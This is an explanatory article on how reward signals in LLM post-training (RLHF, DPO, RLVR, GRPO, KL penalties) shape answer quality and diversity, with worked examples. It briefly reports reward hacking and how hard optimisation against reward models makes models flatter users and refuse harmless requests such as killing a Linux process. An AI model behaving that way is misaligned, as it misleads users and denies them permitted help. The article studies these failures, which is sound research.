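# Reward signal quality and breadth of behaviour in the post-training of large language models

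## Reward signals in post-training and what breadth means

A large language model learns in two phases. During pretraining, a neural network processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, books and code, and learns to predict the next one. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives. Post-training is all the training that follows, and it turns the base model into an assistant or an agent. Its later stages depend on a reward signal, which is whatever scores the model's answers during training. The score can come from people, a second network that imitates people's judgements, or a program that checks the answer against a key.

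The standard post-training recipe dates from 2022, and Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* credits it to InstructGPT, an OpenAI model. OpenAI first trained the model on about 10,000 example answers, then collected comparisons between answers to 33,000 prompts, and finally ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. Recipes have since grown longer, and many now include a stage in which programs score the model's answers. Tülu 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example of such a recipe because the institute published its data, its code and a saved copy of the model from each stage.

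### From base model to assistant

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison et al., 2024) started from Llama 3.1, Meta's family of base models with 8, 70 or 405 billion parameters. Two prompts show what each stage has to work with: "The president of the united states in 2006 was", which has an answer that anyone can look up, and "Write me a short poem about an optimistic goldfish", which does not.

Lambert prints the largest Llama base model's output for the first prompt. It names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order, a deadline in a gambling law and some facts about the Gregorian calendar. The model has the relevant knowledge, but it is completing a web page. Similarly, after "What is the capital of France?" a base model may just generate more questions, about the capitals of Germany and Italy.

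Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. It trains the model to reproduce example answers. For a prompt x and an example answer y*, training lowers the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

where π_θ is the probability that the model gives to a token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The loss shrinks as each token of the example becomes more likely. For the president prompt this does nearly all that anyone needs, since the model picks up the habit of answering and then stopping. The finished Tülu 3 405B gives Bush's name and his dates in office in two sentences.

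The poem is harder to teach this way. Lambert's *Lecture 1*, from the course that accompanies the book, gives a three-line verse as the example answer to the goldfish prompt. The loss penalises every other poem about a goldfish, even if it is better than the example.

### From preference pairs to a score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is based on the observation that people can compare answers they could not have written. Lambert's *Lecture 8* shows two poems about goldfish from competing commercial models. One is in rhyming couplets, and the other rhymes loosely and mentions the goldfish's three-second memory. A reader can quickly pick the better one, even though there is no answer key.

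Each such choice yields a preference pair: a winning answer y_w and a losing answer y_l. To turn pairs into scores, developers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

$$P(\text{winner preferred}) = \sigma(r_w - r_l) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_w - r_l)}}$$

Here r_w and r_l are the scores of the winning and the losing answer, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two poems with equal scores are each predicted to win half the time. A lead of one point gives a predicted win rate of 73 per cent, and a lead of two points gives 88 per cent. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so a score of 4 means nothing by itself, and adding ten points to every answer to a prompt changes no prediction.

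A reward model is a network that learns these scores. It is usually a language model with an extra output layer that computes one number from the network's internal state at the end of the answer. Training minimises −log σ(r_w − r_l) over all the pairs, which raises the winners' scores and lowers the losers'. The trained model can then score poems that no annotator has seen.

In the reinforcement learning itself, the language model samples answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity to maximise is

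$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first term is the average of r(x, y), the score of answer y to prompt x, over the model's answers. The second term is the KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets how strongly the penalty discourages moving away from a reference model, normally the one SFT produced.

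Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches for the same objective without a separate reward model. It exploits the fact that the trade-off between reward and penalty has a best solution that one can write down, and trains directly on the pairs with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta \log \rho_w - \beta \log \rho_l)$$

Here ρ_w is the winner's probability under the model in training, divided by its probability under the reference model, and ρ_l is the same ratio for the loser. This is the Bradley–Terry expression again, with β times the log of the corresponding ratio in place of each score. The winner's probability has to rise more than the loser's, relative to the reference model. Standard DPO uses a fixed set of pairs and generates no new answers during training, so it needs much less compute than full reinforcement learning. Lambert's rule of thumb, as a practitioner,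 is that DPO achieves 80 per cent or more of what full reinforcement learning does. DPO inherits any errors in the preference judgements, just as a reward model does.

Lambert and colleagues used DPO to train Tülu 3 on about 354,000 preference pairs. Language models judged the pairs instead of human annotators, as is now common. After DPO, the 405-billion-parameter model's score rose from 30.4 to 49.8 on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a model judge compares chat answers with those of a rival. Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 63.4 to 59.9.

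### What a verifier returns and how GRPO uses it

Scoring answers to the president prompt doesn't require an estimate of anyone's taste. A verifier is a procedure that checks an answer against a definite criterion, and a programmatic verifier does this in code. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name from the Tülu 3 project, uses the verifier's result as the reward.

Such a program can be very short. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes one from nanochat, a small open codebase for training chat models. The program extracts the final number from a solution to a problem in GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic questions, compares it with the answer key and returns 1.0 or 0.0. For programming tasks, a suite of tests replaces the key, as *DéjàQ* (2026) explains. A verifier for the president prompt might search the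 answer for a name, but a search for "Bush" alone would also accept Jeb Bush, the governor of Florida. For the goldfish poem, a program could count lines or look for rhymes, but it could not measure how good the poem is.

Zeros and ones still have to become changes in the model. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does this by comparison within a group. The model answers the same prompt G times, and the verifier gives the answers the scores R₁ to R_G. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, write the advantage of answer i as

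$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

Suppose the model tries a problem eight times and succeeds twice. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes every token of the correct answers more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely, while a clipping rule removes the incentive to change these probabilities much in a single update. With six successes out of eight, each correct answer has an advantage of only +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73, so training reinforces a correct answer more strongly when successes are rare. Older algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) need an additional network to predict the expected score, whereas GRPO uses the group mean. The scores can come from any source, including a reward model.

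If all eight answers score the same, every numerator is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), the Allen Institute therefore discarded prompts that the model already solved too often for Olmo 3, its later model family.

In Tülu 3, RLVR followed DPO. The 405-billion-parameter model's MATH score went from 59.9 to 67.3, more than making up the earlier loss.

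### Accuracy, coverage and resistance to exploitation

"Signal quality" combines three properties that seldom occur in the same signal. Accuracy is how often the score ranks the model's ordinary answers as its designers would want. Coverage is the range of tasks for which the signal gives a usable score. Resistance to exploitation is how well accuracy holds up once the model is trained to raise the score. A signal can be accurate on ordinary answers but fail on the unusual ones that the model learns to give during training. This failure is called reward hacking, in which the model earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

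| Signal | Accuracy | Coverage | Resistance to exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | Closest to the target in matters of taste; varies with person and framing | Anything a person can compare, but slow and costly | Moderate |
| Reward model | Limited by the judgements it imitates | As wide as its data, and cheap to run | Low |
| Model judge | High on some tasks with a known answer; uncertain elsewhere | Wide | Uncertain |
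| Programmatic verifier | Very high for simple answers, lower for complex expressions | Narrow | High on what it checks, none on the rest |

Human judgement is the nearest thing to a ground truth for the poem, but it is inconsistent. Lambert points out that preferences drift during labelling, depend on how an interface frames the choice, and can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Preferences are also expensive to collect. He describes a typical contract for human data at about $500,000, with much of the first batches thrown away. Reward models exist because no one can pay people to read every answer that a model samples in reinforcement learning.

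A reward model combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and the annotator's culture into one number. Lambert lists the familiar results of optimising hard against that number: answers grow longer, the model tells users what they want to hear, or it refuses harmless requests such as how to kill (stop) a Linux process. The KL penalty limits these effects but does not correct the score.

Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, attribute part of the problem to ordinary reward models giving a score without any written reasoning. A model judge is a language model that reads an answer and gives a verdict, often after reasoning about it and sometimes using a written list of criteria (a rubric). By their argument, a model judge should be harder to fool, but it is still a neural network with tendencies that training could exploit.

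The same work shows that the answer format limits how accurate a programmatic verifier can be. Aggarwal and colleagues collected 168 cases in which math-verify, a rule-based checker, disagreed with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model acting as judge, over whether two mathematical expressions were equivalent. Human labels agreed with o3 in 94 per cent of them. The sample excludes every case on which the two agreed, so this figure is not o3's overall accuracy. One can write a matrix or a piecewise function in many equivalent ways, and fixed rules miss some of them.

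### Task breadth, output diversity and forgetting

"Breadth" can mean three things. Task breadth is the range of tasks that a model does well. Output diversity is how much its answers to the same prompt differ from one another. Retention is how well it keeps the abilities it had before a training stage, and forgetting is the loss of such an ability.

Task breadth differs from freedom from forgetting, because a model's average score can rise across many tasks while it gets worse at some of them. Tülu 3 with 8 billion parameters scored 60.6 on average across its developers' tests after SFT, 64.7 after DPO and 65.1 after RLVR. Over the same stages, its score on six safety tests fell from 93.1 to 87.2 and then to 85.5. Phan and colleagues found a similar loss in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images as well as text. When they trained it on reasoning rewards alone, its performance on a perception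 task fell by 7 per cent.

Output diversity can fall while quality rises. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released checkpoints from every training stage of that model family. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 answers to each prompt from the 7-billion-parameter checkpoints and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. On story prompts, the versions that had gone through SFT, DPO and RLVR beat the base model in more than 97 per cent of comparisons, but the diversity of the stories dropped by 63 per cent. One of these versions used a far more varied vocabulary than the base model, so the sameness is easy to miss in any single story. A language model judged the comparisons, and it may have the same preferences that post-training instils.

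On GSM8K, the version trained to reason step by step reached 93 per cent accuracy, compared with the base model's 56 per cent, but its 16 answers amounted to about 1.3 distinct ones. This loss of variety matters little to someone who wants the right number, but a good deal to someone who wants several story ideas.

Comparisons with a base model need care because it often does not answer when asked directly. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) therefore gives the base model three example answers first. It tests one version with the examples' lists and bold type and another without, since the model also picks up the examples' formatting. Karouzos and colleagues sampled from all models at the same temperature, a setting that controls how random each choice of token is. This temperature was lower than the one recommended for the base model, which if anything understates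 the base model's variety.

### The most accurate signals exist for the fewest tasks

The SFT stage of Tülu 3 used about 940,000 prompts in seven categories: general conversation, knowledge, mathematics, coding, safety, other languages and precise instructions. For RLVR, Lambert and colleagues used verifiers in two of these categories, checking mathematics problems against known answers and precise instructions with code. They could also have used verifiers for coding, as Olmo 3 later did, but not for most of the other categories. About 100,000 of the SFT prompts came from real users' conversations with GPT-4, and few such requests have a known correct answer. Phan and colleagues list translation, summarisation and image captioning as other tasks that do not fit reinforcement learning naturally.

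Developers have to choose between accurate rewards for a few tasks and rewards with systematic errors for many. Preference scores can cover tasks such as writing a poem about a goldfish. A well-written program can't score the poem, but it can check a president's name almost without error.

Even within the tasks it covers, a reward signal directly affects only what it scores. Lambert gives the example prompt "Describe the ocean. Respond in all lowercase." Code can check that the response is in lowercase, but that check gives a dull or false lowercase description the same full score as a good one.

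Behaviour that the reward does not score can improve or worsen during training. During RLVR, the largest Tülu 3 model gained slightly on AlpacaEval 2, from 49.8 to 51.4, and on safety, from 85.5 to 86.7, although no verifier scored either. The smallest model's safety score fell during the same stage. Such changes are side effects of training on something else, and the reward does not determine their direction.

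## How a reward reshapes the probabilities of a model's answers

Reinforcement learning changes how often a model gives each of its possible answers. When the objective is a reward minus a KL penalty, one can calculate exactly the frequencies that perfect training would produce from the reference model's probabilities, the reward for each answer and the strength of the penalty, β.

### The ideal result of training

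Take a single prompt, and let π(y) be the probability of answer y under the model in training. Written as a sum over all possible answers, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

A short proof in *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) finds the distribution that makes J as large as possible. It begins by defining

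$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y)e^{r(y)/β} over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving this definition for r(y) and putting the result into the objective gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the model being trained. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so J is greatest when π equals π*. Training that reaches this maximum therefore multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by e^{r(y)/β} and rescales the results to sum to 1. An answer that the reference model would never give still has zero probability, however high its reward.

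Z is the same for every answer, so it cancels when one answer's probability is divided by another's:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)} \times e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$$

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses this ratio to analyse how training affects the variety of answers. If the reference model gives two answers equally often, the ratio of their probabilities after training grows exponentially with the difference in their scores, so a small difference in score can make one answer much more likely than the other. If two answers have the same score, the exponential factor is 1 and they keep the ratio they had in the reference model, whatever the value of β.

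### Two correct answers under two kinds of reward

Suppose a geometry problem has two correct solutions. Solution A uses algebra, and the reference model gives it with probability 0.30. Solution B requires drawing an extra line, and the reference model gives it with probability 0.03. Wrong answers have a total probability of 0.67, and β is 0.1.

A pass/fail verifier gives solutions A and B a score of 1 and wrong answers a score of 0. These scores multiply the probabilities of A and B by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and those of the wrong answers by 1. After rescaling, A has 90.9 per cent, B has 9.1 per cent and the wrong answers have less than 0.01 per cent. B is three times as common as before, but A is still ten times as common as B.

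Now suppose a model judge gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0.8, perhaps because algebra looks more familiar. The difference of 0.2 multiplies the old ratio by e², or 7.4, so A is now about 74 times as common as B. B's share falls to 1.3 per cent, less than half its share before training, although B is correct.

| Scores for A, B and wrong answers | β | A | B | Wrong | A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
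| Before training | – | 30% | 3% | 67% | 10 to 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 52.0% | 5.2% | 42.8% | 10 to 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.1 | 90.9% | 9.1% | 0.01% | 10 to 1 |
| 1, 0.8, 0 | 0.1 | 98.7% | 1.3% | 0.01% | 74 to 1 |
| 0.8, 1, 0 | 0.1 | 57.5% | 42.5% | 0.04% | 1.4 to 1 |

The second row shows why developers can't just use a much stronger penalty. With β at 1, the model stays so close to its reference that it still gives wrong answers 43 per cent of the time. The last row shows that a graded score can also make a rare answer more likely. B would become as likely as A if its score were 0.23 higher, which is β times the natural logarithm of 10.

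In the ideal case, a pass/fail reward doesn't reduce the variety of correct answers, but it also doesn't correct any existing imbalance among them. *SAGE* (2026) treats this as a flaw of RLVR with a KL penalty, because an unusual strategy that works remains unusual. A graded score can help or harm, depending on whether differences in score reflect real differences in quality.

### Why weak penalties favour a single answer

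Mode collapse occurs when a model concentrates its answers on one or a few of many good possibilities. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this is often the correct solution to the objective developers have chosen, rather than a failure to optimise it. They describe a β of 0.001 as common. At that value, if two answers were equally likely before training and their scores differ by 0.1, the higher-scoring one becomes about 10⁴³ times as probable as the other. If their scores differ by 0.01, it becomes about 22,000 times as probable.

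This matters most for reward models, which rarely give two answers exactly the same score. If the penalty is weak, a tiny error in the score can determine which of two equally good poems the language model writes.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) seems to contradict this by concluding that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. It shows that, with the penalty, every answer that had some probability under the reference model keeps some at the optimum. The mathematics is the same as GX-Chen's, but the paper defines collapse much more narrowly, so an answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ does not count as lost even though no one will ever see it.

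GX-Chen and colleagues also tested the ratio formula in a small simulation with two good answers. One had a score of 0.75, and the other had a score of 1 but was six to seven times less likely under the reference model. Under the formula, the two become equally likely at a β of 0.132. In the simulation, the preference switched from the more common answer to the higher-scoring one as β fell from 0.15 to 0.10.

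Their first test on a language model fits the formula less well. They asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, to choose at random between 1 and 2, and gave full reward for either number if the format was right. They tried a range of penalty strengths and random seeds. In all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty, the model ended up giving only one number, usually 1, which the base model already preferred. Equal rewards should have preserved the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s. Something in training must have removed the other number, unless the base model almost never chose 2.

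### How sampling and updates decide between equal answers

The ideal result doesn't describe how a model reaches it. This matters most when β is zero, as some developers set it for RLVR. The objective is then just the share of correct answers, so a model achieves the maximum whether it always gives A, always gives B or mixes the two.

*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) shows how having no penalty differs from having a very weak one. As the penalty's weight, β, approaches zero, the ideal result approaches the base model with its wrong answers removed and its correct ones in their original proportions. When β is exactly zero, all mixes of correct answers earn the same reward, and no penalty favours one over another. In practice, a very weak penalty may not help much, because the reward dominates each update.

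Sampling affects which correct answers the model keeps giving. If the model in the geometry example gives eight answers, A has a 94 per cent chance of appearing at least once, but B has only a 22 per cent chance. In most groups of eight, training therefore reinforces A and not B. Since probabilities add up to one, making A more likely tends to make B less likely. Once all eight answers are correct, the prompt no longer contributes to GRPO training, and any imbalance between A and B remains.

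Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that there would be a bias towards common answers even without bad luck in sampling. Expected return is the average reward over the model's own answers. They consider a simple model with one adjustable number, or logit, for each possible outcome, and a softmax function that turns these numbers into probabilities. If training follows the exact gradient of the expected return, the ratio of two outcomes changes according to

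$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

Here p is an outcome's current probability and a is its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward. Under a pass/fail reward, two correct outcomes have the same advantage, but the advantage is multiplied by the probability, so the more probable outcome gets a larger update and becomes even more probable.

In the geometry example, with the wrong answers treated as a single outcome, solving this equation gives a ratio of A to B of about 39 to 1 once the model is right 90 per cent of the time, and about 128 to 1 at 99 per cent. The ratio grows from its original 10 to 1 even though the verifier scores both solutions equally and the updates have no randomness.

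The proof by Sinha and colleagues covers expected return alone, so it does not support their conclusion that collapse is inevitable under expected return whatever the algorithm or KL penalty. A KL penalty would pull the ratio back towards 10 to 1. The result also depends on the type of update. Multiplying each answer's probability by a factor based only on that answer's reward would leave the ratio between equally scored answers unchanged. Real language models are also more complicated because all answers share the same parameters, so an update to one answer affects others.

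Still, the bias in the updates helps explain why a model that starts with two equally rewarded answers can lose one of them. GX-Chen's account of the ideal distribution leaves this unexplained, though it does explain why graded scores and weak penalties can favour one answer so heavily.

### Changing the reward to keep rare answers

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a correction to the reward, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). It leaves answers below a chosen threshold alone. Among the sampled answers that reach the threshold, it selects the one that the reference model considers most likely as an anchor, z. Every other good answer y gets the score

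$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\big(\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)$$

The rarer a good answer is under the reference model, the higher its new score. In the geometry example, A is the anchor and keeps its score of 1, while B's score rises to 1.23. This increase exactly offsets A's higher probability under the reference model, so each solution ends up with half of the probability. For tasks without a verifier, the threshold can be an upper percentile of the reward model's scores in each batch.

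In the test with 1 and 2, many of the MARA runs learned to give both numbers about equally often. The evidence from open-ended chat is more mixed. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on real users' prompts with one reward model and tested it with another. MARA scored 1.45 on the test, compared with 1.32 for GRPO. It also gave more functionally distinct answers on average, 4.14 compared with 3.96, but this difference was smaller than the standard errors of about 0.24. A version of MARA with a different KL penalty scored 1.60 and gave 4.62 distinct answers. Neither version improved on GRPO in how much its answers differed in meaning, and both stayed below the untrained model on that measure.

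GX-Chen and colleagues also applied MARA to a model that designs drug molecules. MARA found 4 to 12 per cent more high-scoring molecules than REINVENT, a standard method, though only two of the four gains were statistically significant. In one comparison, REINVENT's molecules covered significantly more structurally distinct groups, 67 against MARA's 59.

Such results may arise partly because MARA balances individual answers rather than ideas. If solution A can be worded in a hundred ways and solution B in only one, giving every text the same probability still makes A a hundred times as common. The method also depends on the reward correctly identifying good answers. A strange answer that the reward model overrates gets a particularly large bonus, because the reference model assigns it a low probability.

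Inverse probability scaling (IPS), the correction that Sinha and colleagues propose, counts outcomes instead. It divides each reward by how often that outcome appears in the group:

$$\tilde r(o) = \frac{r(o)}{\max(\hat p(o), \epsilon)}$$

The estimate p̂(o) is the outcome's share of the sampled answers, and ε limits the reward for extremely rare outcomes. If a group of eight answers has two with outcome A, one with outcome B and five that are wrong, each A gets a reward of 4 and B gets 8.

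In their simple model, this correction makes the probabilities proportional to the rewards. Under a pass/fail reward, A and B would each have half. With scores of 1 and 0.8, they would have 56 and 44 per cent, instead of the 74-to-1 ratio that the KL-penalised objective produces.

Sinha and colleagues tested IPS with GRPO on Gemma-3 4B, a small model from Google, using puzzles with several valid solutions. The share of all valid solutions that appeared in the model's samples rose from 16 to 44 per cent for problems about cause and effect, from 32 to 90 per cent for three-dimensional structures, and from 10 to 61 per cent for logical expressions.

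These gains are large, but the puzzles suit the method unusually well, because each has a small, known set of solutions and a program can check which answers are equivalent. The results also depended on the settings. On the cause-and-effect problems, the share of solutions found ranged from 18 to 44 per cent as Sinha and colleagues varied the group size and ε, and larger groups were not always better.

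The IPS results on drug molecules are harder to interpret. On one task, IPS found 1,478 high-scoring molecules in 5,000 attempts, while REINVENT found one. But in GX-Chen's experiments, REINVENT found 100 molecules in about 1,430 attempts on a task with the same name and threshold. The difference between IPS and REINVENT may therefore be partly due to a weak REINVENT baseline.

IPS also requires a decision about what counts as a different outcome. If the outcome of a maths problem is its final number, every correct solution has the same outcome, so IPS has no way to keep both the algebra and the drawing. Sinha and colleagues found the same limitation in a grid experiment, where IPS kept both equally good destinations but the model used only a few of the possible routes to each.

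### Does another divergence preserve more variety?

KL divergence depends on the order of its two distributions. The usual penalty is reverse KL, D_KL(π_θ‖π_ref), which averages over answers from the model being trained. Forward KL, D_KL(π_ref‖π_θ), averages over the reference model's answers, so it becomes very large if the trained model almost never gives an answer that the reference model often gives. Textbooks therefore describe reverse KL as "mode-seeking" and forward KL as "mass-covering".

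In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to RLVR. They argue that reverse KL narrows the range of solutions, and they recommend forward KL or Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, a symmetric measure that compares both distributions with their average.

GX-Chen and colleagues disagree that adding a forward KL penalty to the reward will necessarily preserve variety. The textbook intuition comes from cases in which a simple model can't match its target, such as fitting a single bell curve to data with two peaks. A language model is flexible enough to represent both peaks. What matters then is the target that the reward and penalty define together, and for a forward KL penalty it is

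$$\pi^*_{\mathrm{fwd}}(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

where Λ is a number larger than the highest reward that makes the probabilities add up to one. Two answers with equal scores still keep their old ratio.

In the geometry example, a forward KL penalty with β at 0.1 and a pass/fail reward gives A a probability of 85 per cent and B 8.5 per cent. With scores of 1 and 0.8, A is about 71 times as common as B, almost the same as the 74 to 1 under reverse KL. The main difference from reverse KL is that wrong answers keep about 6.5 per cent under either reward, whereas reverse KL almost eliminates them. GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that following the gradient of the objective with a forward KL penalty is not the same as minimising forward KL to any fixed target, so the usual intuition about forward KL need not apply.

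This analysis weakens Li's explanation more than the method, because the method applies the reward and penalty to different prompts. Before training, the reference model generates several answers to each prompt. Prompts that it nearly always solves, such as six times out of eight, go into one group, and the rest go into another. The model trains on the reward without a penalty for the harder prompts, while for the easy ones it trains only to stay close to the reference model's correct answers. With forward KL, the training on easy prompts amounts to supervised fine-tuning on correct answers that the model gave before training.

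Li and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they trained to write database queries. Their main measure was pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 sampled answers is correct. On Bird, the test closest to the training data, pass@16 fell from 75.0 per cent before training to 67.7 with GRPO, 71.8 with a reverse KL penalty and 71.6 with their forward KL method, so the direction of the divergence made almost no difference. On Spider, a less similar set of database questions, it fell from 93.2 per cent to 80.6 with reverse KL and 85.7 with forward KL.

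The advantage on Spider could come from forward KL itself or from practising old answers on easy prompts. In another experiment, keeping more variety made single answers less accurate. When Li and colleagues applied the JS term alongside the reward on every prompt, pass@16 on Bird rose to 76.6 per cent, but single-answer accuracy fell to 57.4 per cent, compared with 62.8 per cent for the version that separated the prompts.

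In a mathematics test with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that reverse KL worked better than forward KL, possibly because forward KL kept the model's choices more random than was useful. Lambert argues that reverse KL can protect existing knowledge, since a model can learn a new behaviour without disturbing answers that it doesn't sample.

A penalty's name may not match what the code does. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, analyse the usual implementation of GRPO, which adds an estimate of reverse KL directly to the loss. The estimate is correct on average, but its gradient is not, because the calculation leaves out how changes to the model affect which answers it samples. GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO may have accidentally been applying something closer to forward KL. When Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and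 Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics, an implementation with the correct gradient performed better on mathematics and on science questions outside the training task.

Kruszewski and colleagues use divergences in a way that avoids GX-Chen's objection. They first define a target, the base model with all wrong answers removed, and then train the model to match it. The divergence measures the model's distance from this target instead of acting as a penalty on the reward. Changing a setting called α shifts the divergence gradually from forward KL to reverse KL.

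The test used a 7-billion-parameter model that writes proofs for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The model solved the most problems with settings near forward KL when it had 256 attempts, but it was more accurate with settings near reverse KL when it had a single attempt. The choice of divergence affects which parts of the target a real model learns to match, even when the target contains every correct answer in its original proportion.

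## What training on human preferences keeps and removes

Preference judgements can reward the tone of a reply to someone who is upset, the clarity of an explanation, and the quality of a poem or a joke. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the reward signals for ChatGPT are based on whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them.

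A score learned from people's choices also reflects their tastes, including some that have little to do with quality. Reinforcement learning then amplifies these tastes along with whatever else the score rewards.

### Better summaries, but more alike

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured what preference training adds and removes. They trained LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta, to summarise Reddit posts, first by SFT on example summaries. They then trained the SFT model further by reinforcement learning with PPO, using a reward model trained on about 64,000 human comparisons. Separately, they had the SFT model write 16 summaries of each post and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Best-of-16 sampling, as this is called, uses the preferences without changing the model, so it helps to separate the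 effect of the reward from that of reinforcement learning.

When GPT-4 compared each summary with a reference summary, best-of-16 won most often, followed by RLHF and then SFT. The order was the same on news articles, although the models had trained only on Reddit posts. All three did worse on the news by similar amounts, so RLHF adapted no better than the other two.

The evidence that RLHF generalises better comes from a different task, following instructions. RLHF beat SFT on prompts like those in the training data, and by a wider margin on less familiar ones. The RLHF model's performance fell much less than the SFT model's on the least familiar prompts, which chained several steps together.

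These results depend on GPT-4's judgements, which Kirk and colleagues checked against those of people. For 25 news articles, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF summary to the reference 24 per cent of the time and the SFT summary 8 per cent of the time. Human labellers preferred each summary to the reference 30 per cent of the time. The sample is too small to be conclusive, but some of RLHF's lead on news may reflect GPT-4 preferences that people don't share.

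To measure output diversity, Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 inputs and used three measures:

- **Wording:** the number of distinct sequences of one to five words, corrected for length.
- **Meaning:** how far apart the summaries lie when a network converts each one into a vector.
- **Logic:** how often sentences from different summaries contradict rather than imply each other, according to a model trained to recognise both.

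RLHF summaries were much less varied than SFT summaries in wording and meaning. The logical measure showed no meaningful difference.

Kirk and colleagues also compared summaries of different posts, taking one summary per post. RLHF summaries were again less varied than SFT ones, though the difference was much smaller. Best-of-16 summaries were at least as varied as SFT ones in wording and meaning, even though the same reward model chose them. The reward model alone therefore can't explain why RLHF summaries of different posts resembled one another, and something in the reinforcement learning must have pushed the model towards a common style.

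Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful difference in diversity in their initial tests on instruction following. They suspect that the diversity measures work poorly on long answers, and RLHF models tend to write longer ones. A stronger KL penalty made the summaries worse and even less diverse. The ideal result of training moves closer to the SFT model as the penalty grows, so the actual training must have fallen short of that ideal.

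### How a small majority becomes a uniform style

Variety can shrink even if every rater judges carefully. Suppose 55 per cent of readers prefer rhyming poems about goldfish and 45 per cent prefer free verse. A reward model that fits these preferences exactly scores rhyming poems higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2 points. If the language model wrote both kinds equally often before training, training that reaches its optimum produces 88 per cent rhyming poems with β at 0.1 and 98 per cent with β at 0.05.

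| Readers who prefer rhyme | Rhyming poems, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | 99.97% |

With β at 1, the model's output would match the division among readers, but such a strong penalty also keeps many bad answers. The difficulty arises because a lead of 0.2 points may mean either that nearly everyone finds one poem very slightly better or that readers disagree and one side is a little larger. The reward model can't distinguish between these cases using the vote totals.

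### Familiar wording

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that the preference data themselves push models towards conventional answers. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have met before and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting preference for conventional text typicality bias. They use a base model's log-probability to measure how typical an answer is, and write the reward as

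$$r(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

Here r_true is the answer's real usefulness, α is the strength of the bias, and ε is a noise term that depends only on the prompt. If the base model is also the reference model in training, the ideal result becomes

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

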